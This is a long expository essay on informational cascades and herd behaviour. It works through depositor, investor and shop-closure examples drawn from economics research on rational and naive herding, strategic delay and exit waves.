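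Excludability guarantees learning, but learning can sometimes occur without it. Chen therefore looked for conditions whose failure makes wrong herds possible. One of them, escapability, requires that signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence that any given option is wrong rather than right. If it fails, there is some starting belief from which people may herd on a wrong option. A weaker condition applies to one pair of situations at a time, one where the option is wrong and one where it is best. If even this fails, a wrong herd is possible from every starting belief that rules nothing out. Chen also disproved a conjecture by Kartik and co-authors, which implied that when people have two options and excludability fails, wrong herds are possible from all such starting beliefs.

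Which case applies can depend on the shape of the errors in people's evidence. With bell-shaped errors, Chen's investors learn whether to buy, hold off or sell a small amount. Chen then replaced the bell curve with a lopsided Gumbel distribution. A low reading can still be overwhelming evidence that the share is undervalued, but no high reading can favour a fair valuation over undervaluation by more than about 2.7 to 1. Investors can then wrongly herd on buying from any starting belief that rules nothing out.

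The same asymmetry could matter where danger is growing, because strong evidence of danger can break a herd of people who wrongly stay, while strong evidence of safety can't. If a bank can prove that it is sound but outsiders can never get more than a moderately worrying sign that it isn't, a herd of depositors who wrongly stay can last until the possible loss is large enough to make such a sign reason to leave.

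### Smaller steps

Cascades don't form when depositors can withdraw any share of their savings. In the rising-loss illustration, the same freedom would let people with bad signals reduce their stakes slightly instead of staying in full. If the situation was dangerous, 43 people would typically have about 30 bad signals and 13 good ones. Anyone who could infer all of these signals from people's choices would put the odds of danger at well over a million to one. At the same point in the original illustration, the odds of safety are 5.44 to 1.

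A gap between doing nothing and the smallest possible step matters more than the number of options. Chen gives an example in which people can still herd with infinitely many options. In the bank case, this means replacing the maximum withdrawal with a minimum, so that depositors can withdraw either nothing or any share from half upward. With the same precision and losses as before, a depositor who hears bad news after three good signals would like to withdraw 16 percent of her savings. Because 16 percent is closer to nothing than to half, she withdraws nothing, and nobody learns what she heard.

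Adding an option can make matters worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people may settle early on an attractive intermediate option instead of using their own signals. They add that people often choose round numbers when finer choices are available, which hides some of what they know. Partial exits therefore help most when the steps are small and people use them.

### Letting the best informed speak last

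When one person is better informed than the rest, later decisions can be more accurate if she acts after a herd has formed than if she goes first. If she goes first, everyone copies her and nobody else's signal counts. Suppose one depositor has a signal with precision 0.9, the others have 0.7, and everyone knows this. If she goes first, the whole line is right 90 percent of the time. If she goes after the others have formed a herd, her evidence is strong enough to override theirs. The herd continues if she agrees with it, but if she disagrees, the people after her start using their own signals again. Those who come later end up in a correct cascade about 94 percent of the time.

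Bikhchandani and colleagues report that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts, such as those of the US Navy, have similar rules. The drawback is that people who choose before the expert can't learn from her choice. The arrangement can also fail if she isn't expert enough. By the time a herd has formed, the public odds are 5.44:1, so only someone with a precision above 0.845 would go against it. A depositor with precision 0.8 would join in. She would do the most good by going second, where she acts on her own signal without making everyone else ignore theirs. The eventual cascade would then be right 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if she went first.

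Hiding some early choices works in a similar way. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, give an example in which most signals are right two thirds of the time and a very few are conclusive. If everyone can see all earlier choices, they copy the first person until someone gets a conclusive signal to the contrary, so the initial herd is wrong about a third of the time. If the second person can't see the first person's choice, both act on their own signals, and the herd is wrong about 26 percent of the time.

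These arrangements all require someone to control the order in which people choose, or what each person sees. If people decide for themselves when to choose, the order may not be helpful, because the best informed have the least to gain from waiting and so may go first.

### Right in the end, but too late

A guarantee that people will eventually choose correctly doesn't limit how many will get hurt first. In the example with unbounded signals above, the chance that everyone so far has stayed in a dangerous situation is 3.1 percent after ten people, 0.32 percent after a hundred and 0.03 percent after a thousand. It falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the line. Each time the line doubles in length, these unbroken runs add another 0.22 to the expected number of people who have wrongly stayed. People almost surely stop making mistakes at some point, but the expected number of mistakes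 is infinite because the rare runs that go wrong can last so long.

A rising loss increases the expected harm from long mistaken runs, even though people leave more readily and the runs break sooner. With the loss L fixed at 1, the hundredth person's expected loss from being part of such a run is 0.0032, and the two-hundredth person's is half that. If L grows by 2 percent per person, the expected losses are 0.0071 and 0.0062. They differ so little because the damage from a long mistaken run grows almost as fast as its probability falls.

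How long mistakes last depends on how rare very strong signals are. Brandl and colleagues call learning efficient if the expected number of mistakes is finite. They study a family of signals for which, starting from even odds, the chance of a signal that leaves one of the two situations with a probability below q is roughly proportional to q^α when q is small. A larger α means that very strong signals are rarer. A condition that Rosenberg and Vieille established in 2019 implies that learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient if it is 1 or more. The example above has α = 1. Signals with bell-shaped errors fall outside this family because their strong values are even rarer, and learning from them is also inefficient.

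Brandl and colleagues proved that if α is 1 or more, a planner with a finite budget cannot make learning efficient by controlling what each person learns about earlier choices, even if the planner also pays people to choose one option or the other. Telling people more makes each of them more likely to be right, but also more inclined to follow the herd, so their choices reveal less to those who come later. Telling them less has the opposite effects. A planner who could dictate how each person uses her signal would succeed, so the obstacle is that people choose what is best for themselves.

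The budget is the total the planner must be ready to pay, which can be far more than the planner actually pays. Brandl and colleagues also proved that, with an unlimited budget, learning can be efficient while expected spending is arbitrarily small. The planner lets everyone see all earlier choices and, when the public belief is extreme, offers a reward for going against the herd, such as a reward for leaving when the herd stays. Few people claim it, because only someone with strong evidence of danger would leave when nearly everyone believes the situation is safe. But the offers must, infinitely often, come arbitrarily close to the full value of making the right choice, the point at which people would take the reward whatever their evidence.

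## When following others is rational, and when it is not

Erin keeps her savings in the same bank as Ann and Bob. She has just heard something good about it from a source that is right 70 percent of the time, but all twelve depositors ahead of her have withdrawn. Leaving aside the cash they took out, which could be a reason to withdraw whatever they knew, the argument for following them has five premises:

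1. They have evidence that she lacks.
2. Their choices reveal that evidence.
3. Their evidence is independent, so each choice adds something new.
4. They have the same stakes as she does and the same tolerance of risk.
5. Together, their evidence outweighs hers.

If all five are true, Erin should withdraw. But the queue could look the same to her if some of them were false.

### What the others know, and what they want

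People can act alike without knowing anything that Erin doesn't. If all twelve were reacting to a newspaper report that she has also read, their withdrawals give her no reason to change her mind. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, don't count this as herding, because nobody influenced anybody else.

It is harder to judge whether following others is rational in financial markets. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd on the Street* that traders who plan to sell soon may all study the same information, even if it is unrelated to the asset's value, because each wants to know what other informed traders know. Their evidence is mainly about one another, so an investor who plans to hold her shares for twenty years can learn little from them. But an investor who plans to sell next week may be right to follow them, since she is trying to predict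 the same thing they are.

Even well-informed people's choices may not reveal what they know, because anyone already in a cascade would have made the same choice on either signal. And if some people know more than others, the larger group can be the worse guide. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, mention a result by Callander and Hörner about a person who sees one diner in restaurant A and three in restaurant B, without knowing who arrived first. That person might reasonably conclude that the lone diner came last and had good information, since a badly informed latecomer would have joined the other three. Erin can still learn from choices that reveal only part of what people know, but she has to discount each one by the chance that it would have happened anyway, as Bob did when he thought Ann might need cash for a new roof.

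Differences in stakes can also prevent observers from inferring a depositor's signal from her choice. Suppose, as in the rising-loss illustration, that a depositor who stays gains 1 if the bank is sound and loses L if it is unsound, and that the starting odds are even. A depositor whose savings are mostly insured might have an L of 0.3. She stays even after a bad signal, because the odds of soundness are then 0.43, which is still above 0.3. A depositor with an L of 3 leaves even after a good signal, because the odds are then only 2.33.

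However, Erin needs other people's stakes to match hers only if she wants to copy their choices. If she knows their stakes, she can work out what evidence they must have had and then make her own decision. If the odds of soundness are 5.44 after two informative choices to stay, someone with an L of 2 should stay and someone with an L of 10 should leave.

Whether the others' evidence outweighs hers depends on how reliable her source is. If only two of the twelve withdrawals reveal a signal, she is in the same position as Carol with good news, and should still withdraw. If her source were right 90 percent of the time, she should stay. In practice, she may know how reliable her source is but have to guess about everyone else's. She should therefore be cautious, but she shouldn't automatically favour her own judgement, because the others could have been better informed than she assumes.

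### Counting the same evidence twice

The independence premise is probably the easiest to get wrong. If Ann and Bob were the first two in the queue and both had bad signals, the next ten people would have withdrawn whatever their own signals were, so their withdrawals add no evidence. Before Erin considers her own signal, the odds are therefore (7/3)², or 5.44 to 1. If she counted all twelve withdrawals as separate bad signals, she would get (7/3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1.

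She would withdraw in both cases, so nobody could detect the mistake from her choice until more news arrived. Two more good signals would then persuade her to stay if she had counted correctly, but she would need twelve if she had counted all twelve withdrawals.

The correction is fairly simple in a queue where everyone sees everyone ahead of them, but in other settings it can require people to do things that look perverse. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, consider cases in which two people have watched a third but not each other, and a fourth watches all of them. For example, suppose depositors can withdraw any share of their savings, and each withdraws a share equal to their estimate of the probability that the bank is unsound. Ann withdraws 93 percent. Bob and Carol each see this and withdraw 70 percent. Dan sees all three withdrawals and has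 no news of his own.

Ann's choice reflects evidence worth three bad signals of precision 0.7. Bob's belief is worth only one bad signal, although he saw what Ann did, so his own evidence must have been worth two good signals. The same is true of Carol. Together, that makes three bad signals and four good ones, so Dan should withdraw only 30 percent. All three people he watched think the bank is probably unsound, but he should conclude from their choices that it is probably sound. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation, because the more Ann withdrew, the less Dan should withdraw, given what Bob and Carol did. They prove that someone who never anti-imitates can, in effect, imitate at most one of the people who share a common source.

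Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount repeated information fully when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model people who don't discount it at all. These people learn from others' choices but overlook that those others were learning from choices too, so they treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's private signal.

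Eyster and Rabin show how much damage this can do by choosing a setting in which rational people always learn the truth. Signals come in every strength, and choices are fine-grained enough to reveal exactly what each person believes. The table applies their model to a sound bank where the first two depositors happen to hear bad news and the next eight hear good news. Each piece of news is as strong as a signal of precision 0.7.

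| Depositor | News | Share withdrawn if rational | Share withdrawn if naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | bad | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | bad | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | good | 70% | 84% |
| Dan | good | 50% | 97% |
| Fifth | good | 30% | 99.9% |
| Tenth | good | 0.6% | virtually 100% |

Carol treats Ann's and Bob's withdrawals as two separate reports, although Bob's already includes what he learned from Ann. She therefore counts Ann's signal twice. Dan counts it four times: once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. The count doubles with each additional depositor, so the tenth counts Ann's signal 256 times and her own once.

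Eyster and Rabin proved that a naive group can become certain of something false even though strong contrary signals keep arriving. In their main simulation, this happened about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive players were at least 95 percent confident of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2 percent of rational players. Naive groups also always become certain of one answer or the other. Sánchez Peña (2026) found and repaired a gap in the proof of this last result without changing the conclusion.

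Rational people can't often be both confident and wrong, whatever they can observe. If the starting odds are even, the chance that a rational person is at least q confident in something false is at most (1 − q)/q. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 1 in 99. In a cascade, the public belief is too weak for the crowd to be very confident, so a group that is often both certain and wrong must be making some error in reasoning.

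Watching others can also leave naive people worse off on average, which never happens to rational people. Suppose the loss from withdrawing the wrong share is the fourth power of its distance from the right share. Someone who knows nothing can withdraw half and lose 1/16. In the simulation, naive herders end up entirely wrong about one time in nine, so they lose about 1/9 on average. If losses were squared instead, someone who knows nothing would lose 1/4, and naive herders would still gain from watching.

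More private evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Eyster and Rabin also studied a model in which three people take turns indefinitely and get a new signal each turn. Any of them would learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but together they can become certain of the wrong answer.

One objection to Eyster and Rabin's theory is that, in most experiments, people give others' choices too little weight. They reply that the harm comes mainly from how people weigh others' signals against each other. Someone can give the crowd as a whole too little weight and still give its earliest members far too much. I think this is a good reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because in the binary model naive and rational people make the same choices and differ only in confidence.

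The difference in confidence matters more when the possible loss is growing. In the rising-loss illustration, L eventually becomes high enough for a bad signal to make someone leave. If people took every decision to stay as a new good signal, that point would never come, because their estimate of the odds of safety would be multiplied by 2.33 with each person, while L would be multiplied by only 1.02. Such a naive herd would last indefinitely even in a dangerous situation, where a rational herd would almost certainly collapse eventually.

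### When nobody has left

If danger is growing, much of the evidence people get from others is that nobody has left yet. This is more reassuring the more likely it is that someone who knew of the danger would have left.

Suppose twenty people could have left and all of them have stayed. If the situation is dangerous, each has an independent 30 percent chance of having found out, and if it is safe, everyone stays. If anyone who found out would leave at once, the chance that all twenty would still be there despite the danger is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08 percent, so their presence multiplies the odds of safety by about 1,250. If only one in ten of those who found out would have left by now, their presence multiplies the odds by 1.8. If none of them would have left, their presence is no evidence of safety.

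People who know of a danger may stay because they can't get out, or because they still expect to gain more than they lose. Eyster and Rabin's 2013 paper gives a medical example of the second reason. Doctors see which medicines earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent, so a few failures are only weak evidence that a medicine is bad. A doctor who has reason to think a medicine cured one patient should give it up only after six failures in a row.

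In one case, a single doctor has an early success with a medicine, and all eleven doctors in the next period try it. Nine of them treat five patients or fewer and never give it up. The other two switch after six patients. The nine would have continued even if every patient had died, so their persistence is not evidence that the medicine works. The two who switched must each have seen six failures. The next doctor should therefore try something else, even though most of the doctors stayed with the medicine.

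The same reasoning applies to a depositor who should leave once the monthly hazard passes a certain level. If she is still in, she presumably thinks the hazard is below that level this month, but she may expect it to be above that level next month. Someone who joins because of her and plans to stay for a year has mistaken her judgement about this month for a judgement about the whole year.

The people still visible may also be the ones who haven't been hurt yet. Suppose a hundred people trade shares with borrowed money and discuss it in an online forum, and those who lose everything stop posting. If each trader has a 5 percent chance of losing everything each month, about 54 would still be posting after a year, none of whom would have lost everything. A newcomer who doesn't know how many people started can't distinguish this from a safe strategy that 54 people adopted. If she knows there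 were a hundred, the 46 missing people are strong evidence of danger, unless people often leave the forum for other reasons.

When a loss would hit everyone at once, the number of survivors adds no evidence about the risk. A thousand depositors whose bank has lasted a year have observed one bank survive for one year. If the hazard is rising, this may be only weak evidence that the bank is safe. Suppose the bank is either perfectly safe or has a hazard of 0.1 percent in the first month that grows by 0.1 points every month. Even the dangerous bank has a 92 percent chance of lasting the year, so its survival multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.08. If the bank is dangerous, its monthly hazard has risen from 0.1 percent in the first month to 1.3 percent in the thirteenth.

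### Good for each, wasteful for all

Suppose Ann and Bob have withdrawn. Carol should now follow them whatever her own signal is, but she acts on her signal instead, and everyone after her knows this. Her chance of choosing correctly falls from 84 to 70 percent, but the chance that the eventual cascade is correct rises from 84 to 90 percent. With a thousand people behind her, she gives up 0.14 correct choices on average, and they gain about 50. She has no reason to do this unless she cares about those people, and this information externality makes cascades wasteful.

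Sometimes copying doesn't even help the person who copies. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*. Ann, Bob and Carol choose in turn, and each has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. Anyone whose evidence is balanced chooses a default option, which for bank depositors could be withdrawing. If Ann withdraws, Bob will too, whatever his own signal, so Carol can't infer his signal from his choice. Carol is right 93.6 percent of the time when Bob can see Ann's choice and 97.2 percent when he can't. Bob is right 90 percent of the time in both cases.

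Seeing one more person's choice can't harm a rational person, since she can ignore it. But it may change how she acts, and so what others can learn from her. Noguchi and colleagues found that the best arrangement of who sees whose choices depends on how common conclusive signals are. If they are rare and ordinary signals are fairly accurate, the last person does best when many of the people before her have chosen independently. When conclusive signals are more common, it is better for more people to see all the earlier choices, because anyone who then departs from a long run of identical choices reveals that she has strong evidence.

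Bob's copying harms Carol because he has a signal of his own that she can no longer infer. Copying can help others when the people who copy have no signal of their own. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies an endless line of people choosing between a safe option, such as leaving, and a risky one, such as staying. Some know whether the risky option is good, and the rest have no private evidence. Some also have such low costs that they always take the risky option, while the others should take it only if it is good. Each person sees how many of the last few people took the risky option, but not what they knew or what their costs were.

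For example, suppose half the people have high costs, 20 percent know the truth, and everyone sees the last five choices. A run of five risky choices multiplies the odds that the option is good by 2.5 if uninformed people with high costs never copy, and by 7.2 if they always copy such a run.

Copying can be rational simply because others copy too, since copying lets runs of risky choices last longer. If the option is bad, an informed person with high costs will eventually arrive and end the run. If it is good, a run that all uninformed people copy never ends. An observer who sees five risky choices can't tell how long the run has lasted, but when people copy, it is more likely to be a long one that many informed people have joined. Suppose an uninformed person should copy only if seeing the run raises the odds that the option is good at least fourfold. Copying would then be rational in a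 group where all uninformed people copied, but not in one where none did. Antić and Pei prove that when both patterns are possible, everyone does at least as well in the group that copies.

The effect can reverse if people don't know about the risky option until they see someone take it or learn the truth about it. Copying then keeps more uninformed people aware of the option, including those with low costs, who take it without knowing whether it is good. This makes runs less informative when most people have low costs and few are informed. The result also depends on informed people refusing the risky option as soon as they know it is bad. If they stayed a while to collect a little more, a long run would be less reassuring.

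### Whether the group is irrational

People can't always avoid a wrong cascade by reasoning more carefully about one another. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) shows this using a formal logic of knowledge and belief. In its example, people take turns drawing a ball from an urn that holds either two white balls and one black or two black and one white. Each person puts the ball back without showing anyone else, then announces which mix they think the urn holds.

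The model includes every combination of urn and draws that people can't yet rule out. When someone announces a guess, everyone deletes the combinations in which she would have guessed differently. If the first two people both drew white, a cascade begins with the third, so her guess gives no one a reason to delete any. Baltag and colleagues prove that the same is true of every later guess. People in the model can reason without limit about what others know, including what others know about them. By the third guess, it is common knowledge that a cascade has formed.

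Knowing that they are in a cascade doesn't help people, because it gives them no new information about the urn. The third person knows that nobody will learn anything from her guess, but the two white balls drawn before hers are still better evidence than her one black ball. Baltag and colleagues get the same result in a second model, in which people count the balls in favour of each urn instead of calculating probabilities.

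*Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (2019) proves that, even among forward-looking people who discount later payoffs, the probability of a cascade approaches one as the group grows. The model does allow more cooperative strategies, in which people reveal more of what they know.

Baltag and colleagues compare cascades to a tragedy of the commons and describe the group's failure as "irrationality," in quotation marks. Whether the word fits depends on whether we count every member's private signal as part of the group's evidence. If we do, the group has overwhelming evidence for one urn but settles on the other. If we count only what members have made public, the group believes exactly what its evidence supports. I prefer to call such a group wasteful rather than irrational, because no one in it has made a mistake and its members do better on average than they would alone.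 A group of naive herders is different because its members do reason badly.

People can also waste information by being too cautious. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, Ravichandran (2026) models what philosophers call pessimism traps, in which people make less ambitious choices because their predecessors did, and designs subsidies to get communities out of them.

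In the urn example, the group could escape the cascade if everyone announced the colour they drew. Baltag and colleagues doubt that this would work as well outside the laboratory, since people can't share everything relevant, and sharing only some of it may not prevent a cascade. They conclude that the only sure and practical protection is enough people ignoring public information and relying on their own observations. That seems too pessimistic. When depositors can withdraw any share of their savings, for instance, their choices reveal all their signals without anyone acting against their own interests.

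### Following for reputation or acceptance

People can also have good reasons to follow others besides learning from them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for the managers but inefficient for society. They argued that managers herd in this way only if better managers' signals tend to agree, so that acting alike makes a manager look able. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the model produces herding without this condition, except in special cases.

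An example shows how little we can infer from such a herd. Suppose a fund manager in an overpriced market loses 1 if she stays and prices collapse. If she sells alone and prices keep rising, she loses her job, which she counts as a loss of 5. Otherwise she loses nothing. She should sell only if she thinks the chance of a collapse is more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. At 60 percent, she expects to lose 0.6 by staying and 2 by selling, so she stays. An outsider who sees her stay can conclude only that she isn't almost sure of a collapse. If she sells, however, the outsider should treat it as a serious warning.

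Bernheim (1994) studied conformity as a way of gaining status. In his model, a person's status depends on what others think of their character or tastes, which they can only infer from the person's actions. People follow their own preferences when status matters little to them, but when it matters enough, many people with different preferences follow the same rigid standard.

In a small town, leaving money in the local bank might be a sign of loyalty. Depositors who privately want to withdraw could then stay so that their neighbours don't think badly of them. That may be sensible, given how much they value their neighbours' opinion, but Erin would learn almost nothing about the bank from seeing them stay. She would learn more from what they did with accounts that nobody else in town knew about.

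## Waiting for others to move first, and leaving in waves

In the models so far, each person decides when her turn comes. Real depositors can usually choose when to withdraw, and may prefer to see what others do first. Waiting can give a depositor more evidence, but her money stays at risk in the meantime, and she learns nothing from the others if they all wait too. In most of the models below, one person's exit still affects others only as evidence and doesn't cost them any money.

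### Why not everyone can wait

Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 units in a bank that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An unsound bank has a 10 percent chance of failing each week and is bound to fail eventually. Each has heard a warning with probability 0.7 if the bank is unsound and 0.3 if it is sound. Withdrawing costs a penalty of 60 units, so it makes sense only if the bank is more than 60 percent likely to be unsound. Anyone who has heard no warning stays.

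Ann has heard a warning, so she puts the chance that the bank is unsound at 70 percent. Withdrawing now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 units more to her than staying for good. Whether she can do better by waiting a week depends on Bob:

- If Bob withdraws at once whenever he has heard a warning, Ann can wait and follow him only if he goes. That is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 60, or about 12.2 units, so she should wait.
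- If Bob waits too, she learns nothing from him. Withdrawing a week later is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 7.2 units, so she should go now.

If both follow the same rule, then, it can't be "go at once" or "wait." The only rule that neither would want to abandon is to withdraw straight away with a probability of 82 percent, which makes waiting worth exactly 10 units as well. (They could also agree that Ann goes first, but that brings back a fixed order.)

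Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analysed this problem for firms deciding when to invest. Having an opportunity to invest is a sign that times are good, but each firm would like to see whether others have opportunities too. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, delay cancels out everything the firms could have gained by watching one another. The same is true of Ann, who expects 10 units whether or not she can see Bob.

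Waiting can also stop people from acting at all. If both depositors have heard warnings, there is a 3 percent chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as good news. If the bank survives the week, each puts the chance that it is unsound at 54 percent, which is too low to justify the penalty, so neither ever withdraws. If they had shared their warnings, they would have put it at 83 percent.

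Two warned people are less likely to both wait as the hazard rises. At a weekly hazard of 1 percent, Ann and Bob each act on a warning with probability 71 percent, and the chance that both wait is 8 percent. At 20 percent, they each act with probability 97 percent, and the chance that both wait is below 0.1 percent. Above about 21 percent, nobody who has heard a warning waits. A higher hazard hurts them, but it also makes them reveal what they know. Chamley and Gale found a similar pattern when they varied the time between decisions. If firms can react almost immediately, they lose little by waiting, the decisions are over quickly, and investment may collapse even though it would have been profitable. If reactions are slow enough, herding disappears.

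Adding firms to a large group hardly changes the rate of investment, because the extra firms just join those who are waiting. A period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse.

### The best informed go first

Ann and Bob had equally good information. When some people have better information than others, the best informed have the least reason to wait. Someone whose signal is right 90 percent of the time gains nothing by first watching a person whose signal is right 70 percent of the time, because she would follow her own signal anyway. The other person could raise his accuracy from 70 to 90 percent by watching her.

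Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, modeled people who know how precise their own signals are, but not how precise anyone else's are. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, each person will wait only so long for somebody else to act, and those with better information set shorter limits. When someone acts, the others can infer that she is the best informed, and they all copy her immediately.

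The whole group then relies on one signal, so if the best-informed person has a precision of 0.75, everyone is right 75 percent of the time. When people act in a fixed order, even those with a precision of 0.7 end up in a correct cascade 84 percent of the time. Letting people choose when to act can also discourage them from learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Aghamolla in which people choose to remain imperfectly informed even when information is free, because this pushes others to act sooner.

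Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected Zhang's result by showing that the cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, though people still delay in the corrected version. Wagner (2018) found that when people's information rules out cascades, every robust equilibrium involves delay. How long a person is willing to wait then gives others a noisy signal of what she knows.

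### Business as usual, then a crash

In these models, people have all their private information at the start, but when danger is growing, they usually learn as they go. In *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, Caplin and Leahy (1994) divided this process into three stages. At first, people stick to their routines, so what they learn stays private. Then some learn enough to change their behaviour, which reveals information to others. Finally, everyone else responds.

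For example, suppose a thousand depositors start out 90 percent sure that their bank is sound. Each hears one private rumour a month, which is right 60 percent of the time, and leaves once she thinks the bank is more likely unsound than sound. This takes at least six more bad rumours than good ones, so nobody can leave in the first five months. If the bank is unsound, the depositors will have heard about 3,000 bad rumours and 2,000 good ones by then. Anyone who knew these totals would be almost certain that the bank was unsound, but each depositor knows only the five rumours she has heard herself.

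After the sixth month, everyone who has heard six bad rumours in a row leaves. That is about 47 people if the bank is unsound and 4 if it is sound, so the remaining depositors can easily tell which it is. Each of the 47 heard only one more rumour that month, similar to the previous five.

This example leaves out the incentive to wait. Each of the 47 would do better to stay a little longer and see whether the other 46 go. Caplin and Leahy's model includes that incentive, but it assumes an infinitely large population, where people's actions reveal either nothing or everything. We need a model with a finite number of people to see how information can come out gradually.

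### A street of shops

*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010; published 2011) presents a model with two layers of uncertainty. The overall state is high or low, and each person is either a good type, who gains by staying, or a bad type, who loses by staying. Good types are more common in the high state. At first, nobody knows the state or their own type.

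This example uses shops on a new street, which is equally likely to be busy (the high state) or slow (the low state). On a busy street 70 percent of shops are good, meaning they suit the local customers, and on a slow one 30 percent are. The rest are bad. Each shopkeeper pays 0.5 units of rent a month. A good shop has a 10 percent chance each month of getting a big order worth 10 units, and a bad shop never gets one. A good shop makes 0.5 units a month on average, and a bad one loses 0.5. Everyone can see which shops have closed, but not which have had an order. A shop that closes can't reopen.

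A single order proves that a shop is good, so its owner stays for good. An owner who has had no order becomes steadily more pessimistic. If p is her current probability that the shop is good and λ is the monthly chance of an order for a good shop, then after another month without one her probability is

new p = p(1 − λ) ÷ (p(1 − λ) + 1 − p).

With λ = 0.1, the probability falls from p = 0.5 to 0.47 after one month, 0.37 after five and 0.26 after ten. The expected loss from another month's rent keeps growing, even though the shop itself hasn't changed.

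Suppose first that she can't see the other shops. She should stay as long as the chance of an order, multiplied by what an order is worth, exceeds the rent. An order is worth 10 units immediately. She also learns from it that the shop is good, and at an interest rate of 5 percent a month the future profits are worth another 10. She should therefore stay while 0.1 × p × 20 is more than 0.5, which means while p is above 25 percent. Without an order, she closes after eleven months. If she considered only next month's earnings, she would close as soon as p fell below 50 percent, after one month. She stays longer, even though she loses money on average, because she may still discover that the shop is good.

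If she has no order, she should close after three months on a slow street and after nineteen on a busy one. She can learn about the street by watching the other shops, because only owners without orders close, and a slow street has more of them.

### The quiet phase

Murto and Välimäki derived their most exact results for large groups of people who can act at almost any moment. If we keep the threshold at 25 percent, the three closing times become 2.4 months on a street known to be slow, 18.5 months on one known to be busy, and 10.4 months for a shopkeeper who can't see the others.

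No one closes for the first 10.4 months, so the owners learn nothing from each other. Then all the owners without orders reach 25 percent together. If they all closed at once, the number of closures would show whether the street is slow or busy, because about 80 percent of shops on a slow street have had no order by then, compared with 53 percent on a busy one. Any one owner would therefore rather pay another day's rent to find out. But if they all stayed, nobody would learn anything, and they would lose money on average by staying. So each closes with a small probability, just high enough to make the others equally willing to stay or close.

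Closures are then rare, and each day without one suggests that the street is busy. That good news exactly offsets the bad news of another day without an order, so an owner continues to put the probability that her shop is good at 25 percent. As the months pass without an order, she has to be more and more confident that the street is busy for that probability to stay the same.

| Months since opening | Belief that the street is busy, without an order | Chance that a closure sets off a collapse, if slow | Chance that a collapse has already happened, if slow |
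|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 | 49% | 37% | 34% |
| 14 | 62% | 40% | 63% |
| 16 | 77% | 43% | 83% |
| 18 | 95% | 46% | 97% |

In a collapse, every owner who has had no order closes. On a slow street, there is a 17 percent chance that no collapse has happened after sixteen months. In that case, the owners without orders believe there is a 77 percent chance that the street is busy. Their reasoning is correct, but because the street is actually slow, they should have left more than a year earlier.

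### One closure and what follows

Suppose one shop closes after twelve months, which means its owner has had no orders. By then, 78 percent of shops on a slow street have had none, compared with 50 percent on a busy street, so the closure lowers the other owners' belief that the street is busy from 49 to 38 percent. For an owner who hasn't had an order, the estimated chance that her own shop is good falls from 25 to 22 percent.

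Now she would rather close than carry on as before. All the owners without orders are in the same position, but again they can't all close at once, because each would then prefer to wait a moment and see how many others closed. So they randomise again, with a much higher chance of closing than in the quiet phase, in rounds that follow one another almost immediately. Each round in which somebody closes leads to another. If nobody closes, that is good news, and beliefs return to exactly where they were before the first closure. This burst of departures, set off by one departure after a quiet period, is called an exit wave.

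Murto and Välimäki's formulas imply that a wave spreads like the start of an epidemic. After twelve months, each closure leads on average to 0.79 more in the next round if the street is busy, and to 1.24 if it is slow. Because the average on a busy street is below one, a wave there must die out, and it does so after about five closures on average, including the first. A wave on a slow street can also die out, but it has a 37 percent chance of growing into a collapse. Waves that die out have the same average size on both streets, so the survivors of such a wave know no more about the street than they did before it began.

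These averages don't depend on the number of shops, so the outcome remains random even in a very large group. The law of large numbers doesn't make the owners' behaviour predictable, even with ten thousand shops, when their combined experience would reveal the state of the street almost perfectly. If hundreds of closures were likely in the next round, owners would learn so much by waiting that they wouldn't close before it. Each owner's chance of closing therefore shrinks as the group grows, and the expected number of closures in the second round stays near one. Whether the collapse comes in the eleventh month or the sixteenth depends on what a handful of owners happen to do.

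Murto and Välimäki show that shopkeepers don't need to decide by chance whether to close if their costs differ and each knows only their own. The owners with the highest costs then leave first, and the path of exits is almost the same as if they had randomised. Their neighbours don't know whose costs are highest, so the closures still look random to them.

### Who gains and who loses

On a busy street, owners without orders close after 18.5 months, as they would if they had known about the street from the start. On a slow street, they close after 13.4 months on average in this example. They should have closed after 2.4 months, and would have closed after 10.4 if they couldn't see one another. Murto and Välimäki proved that in a large group with fast reactions, almost nobody leaves earlier than she would if she knew the state, so nearly all the mistakes are staying too long.

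The owners of good shops benefit from this. If they can't see one another, one in three closes before getting a first order. If they can, that falls to one in four on a slow street and one in seven on a busy one. The owners of bad shops, however, pay an average of three extra months' rent on a slow street and eight on a busy one.

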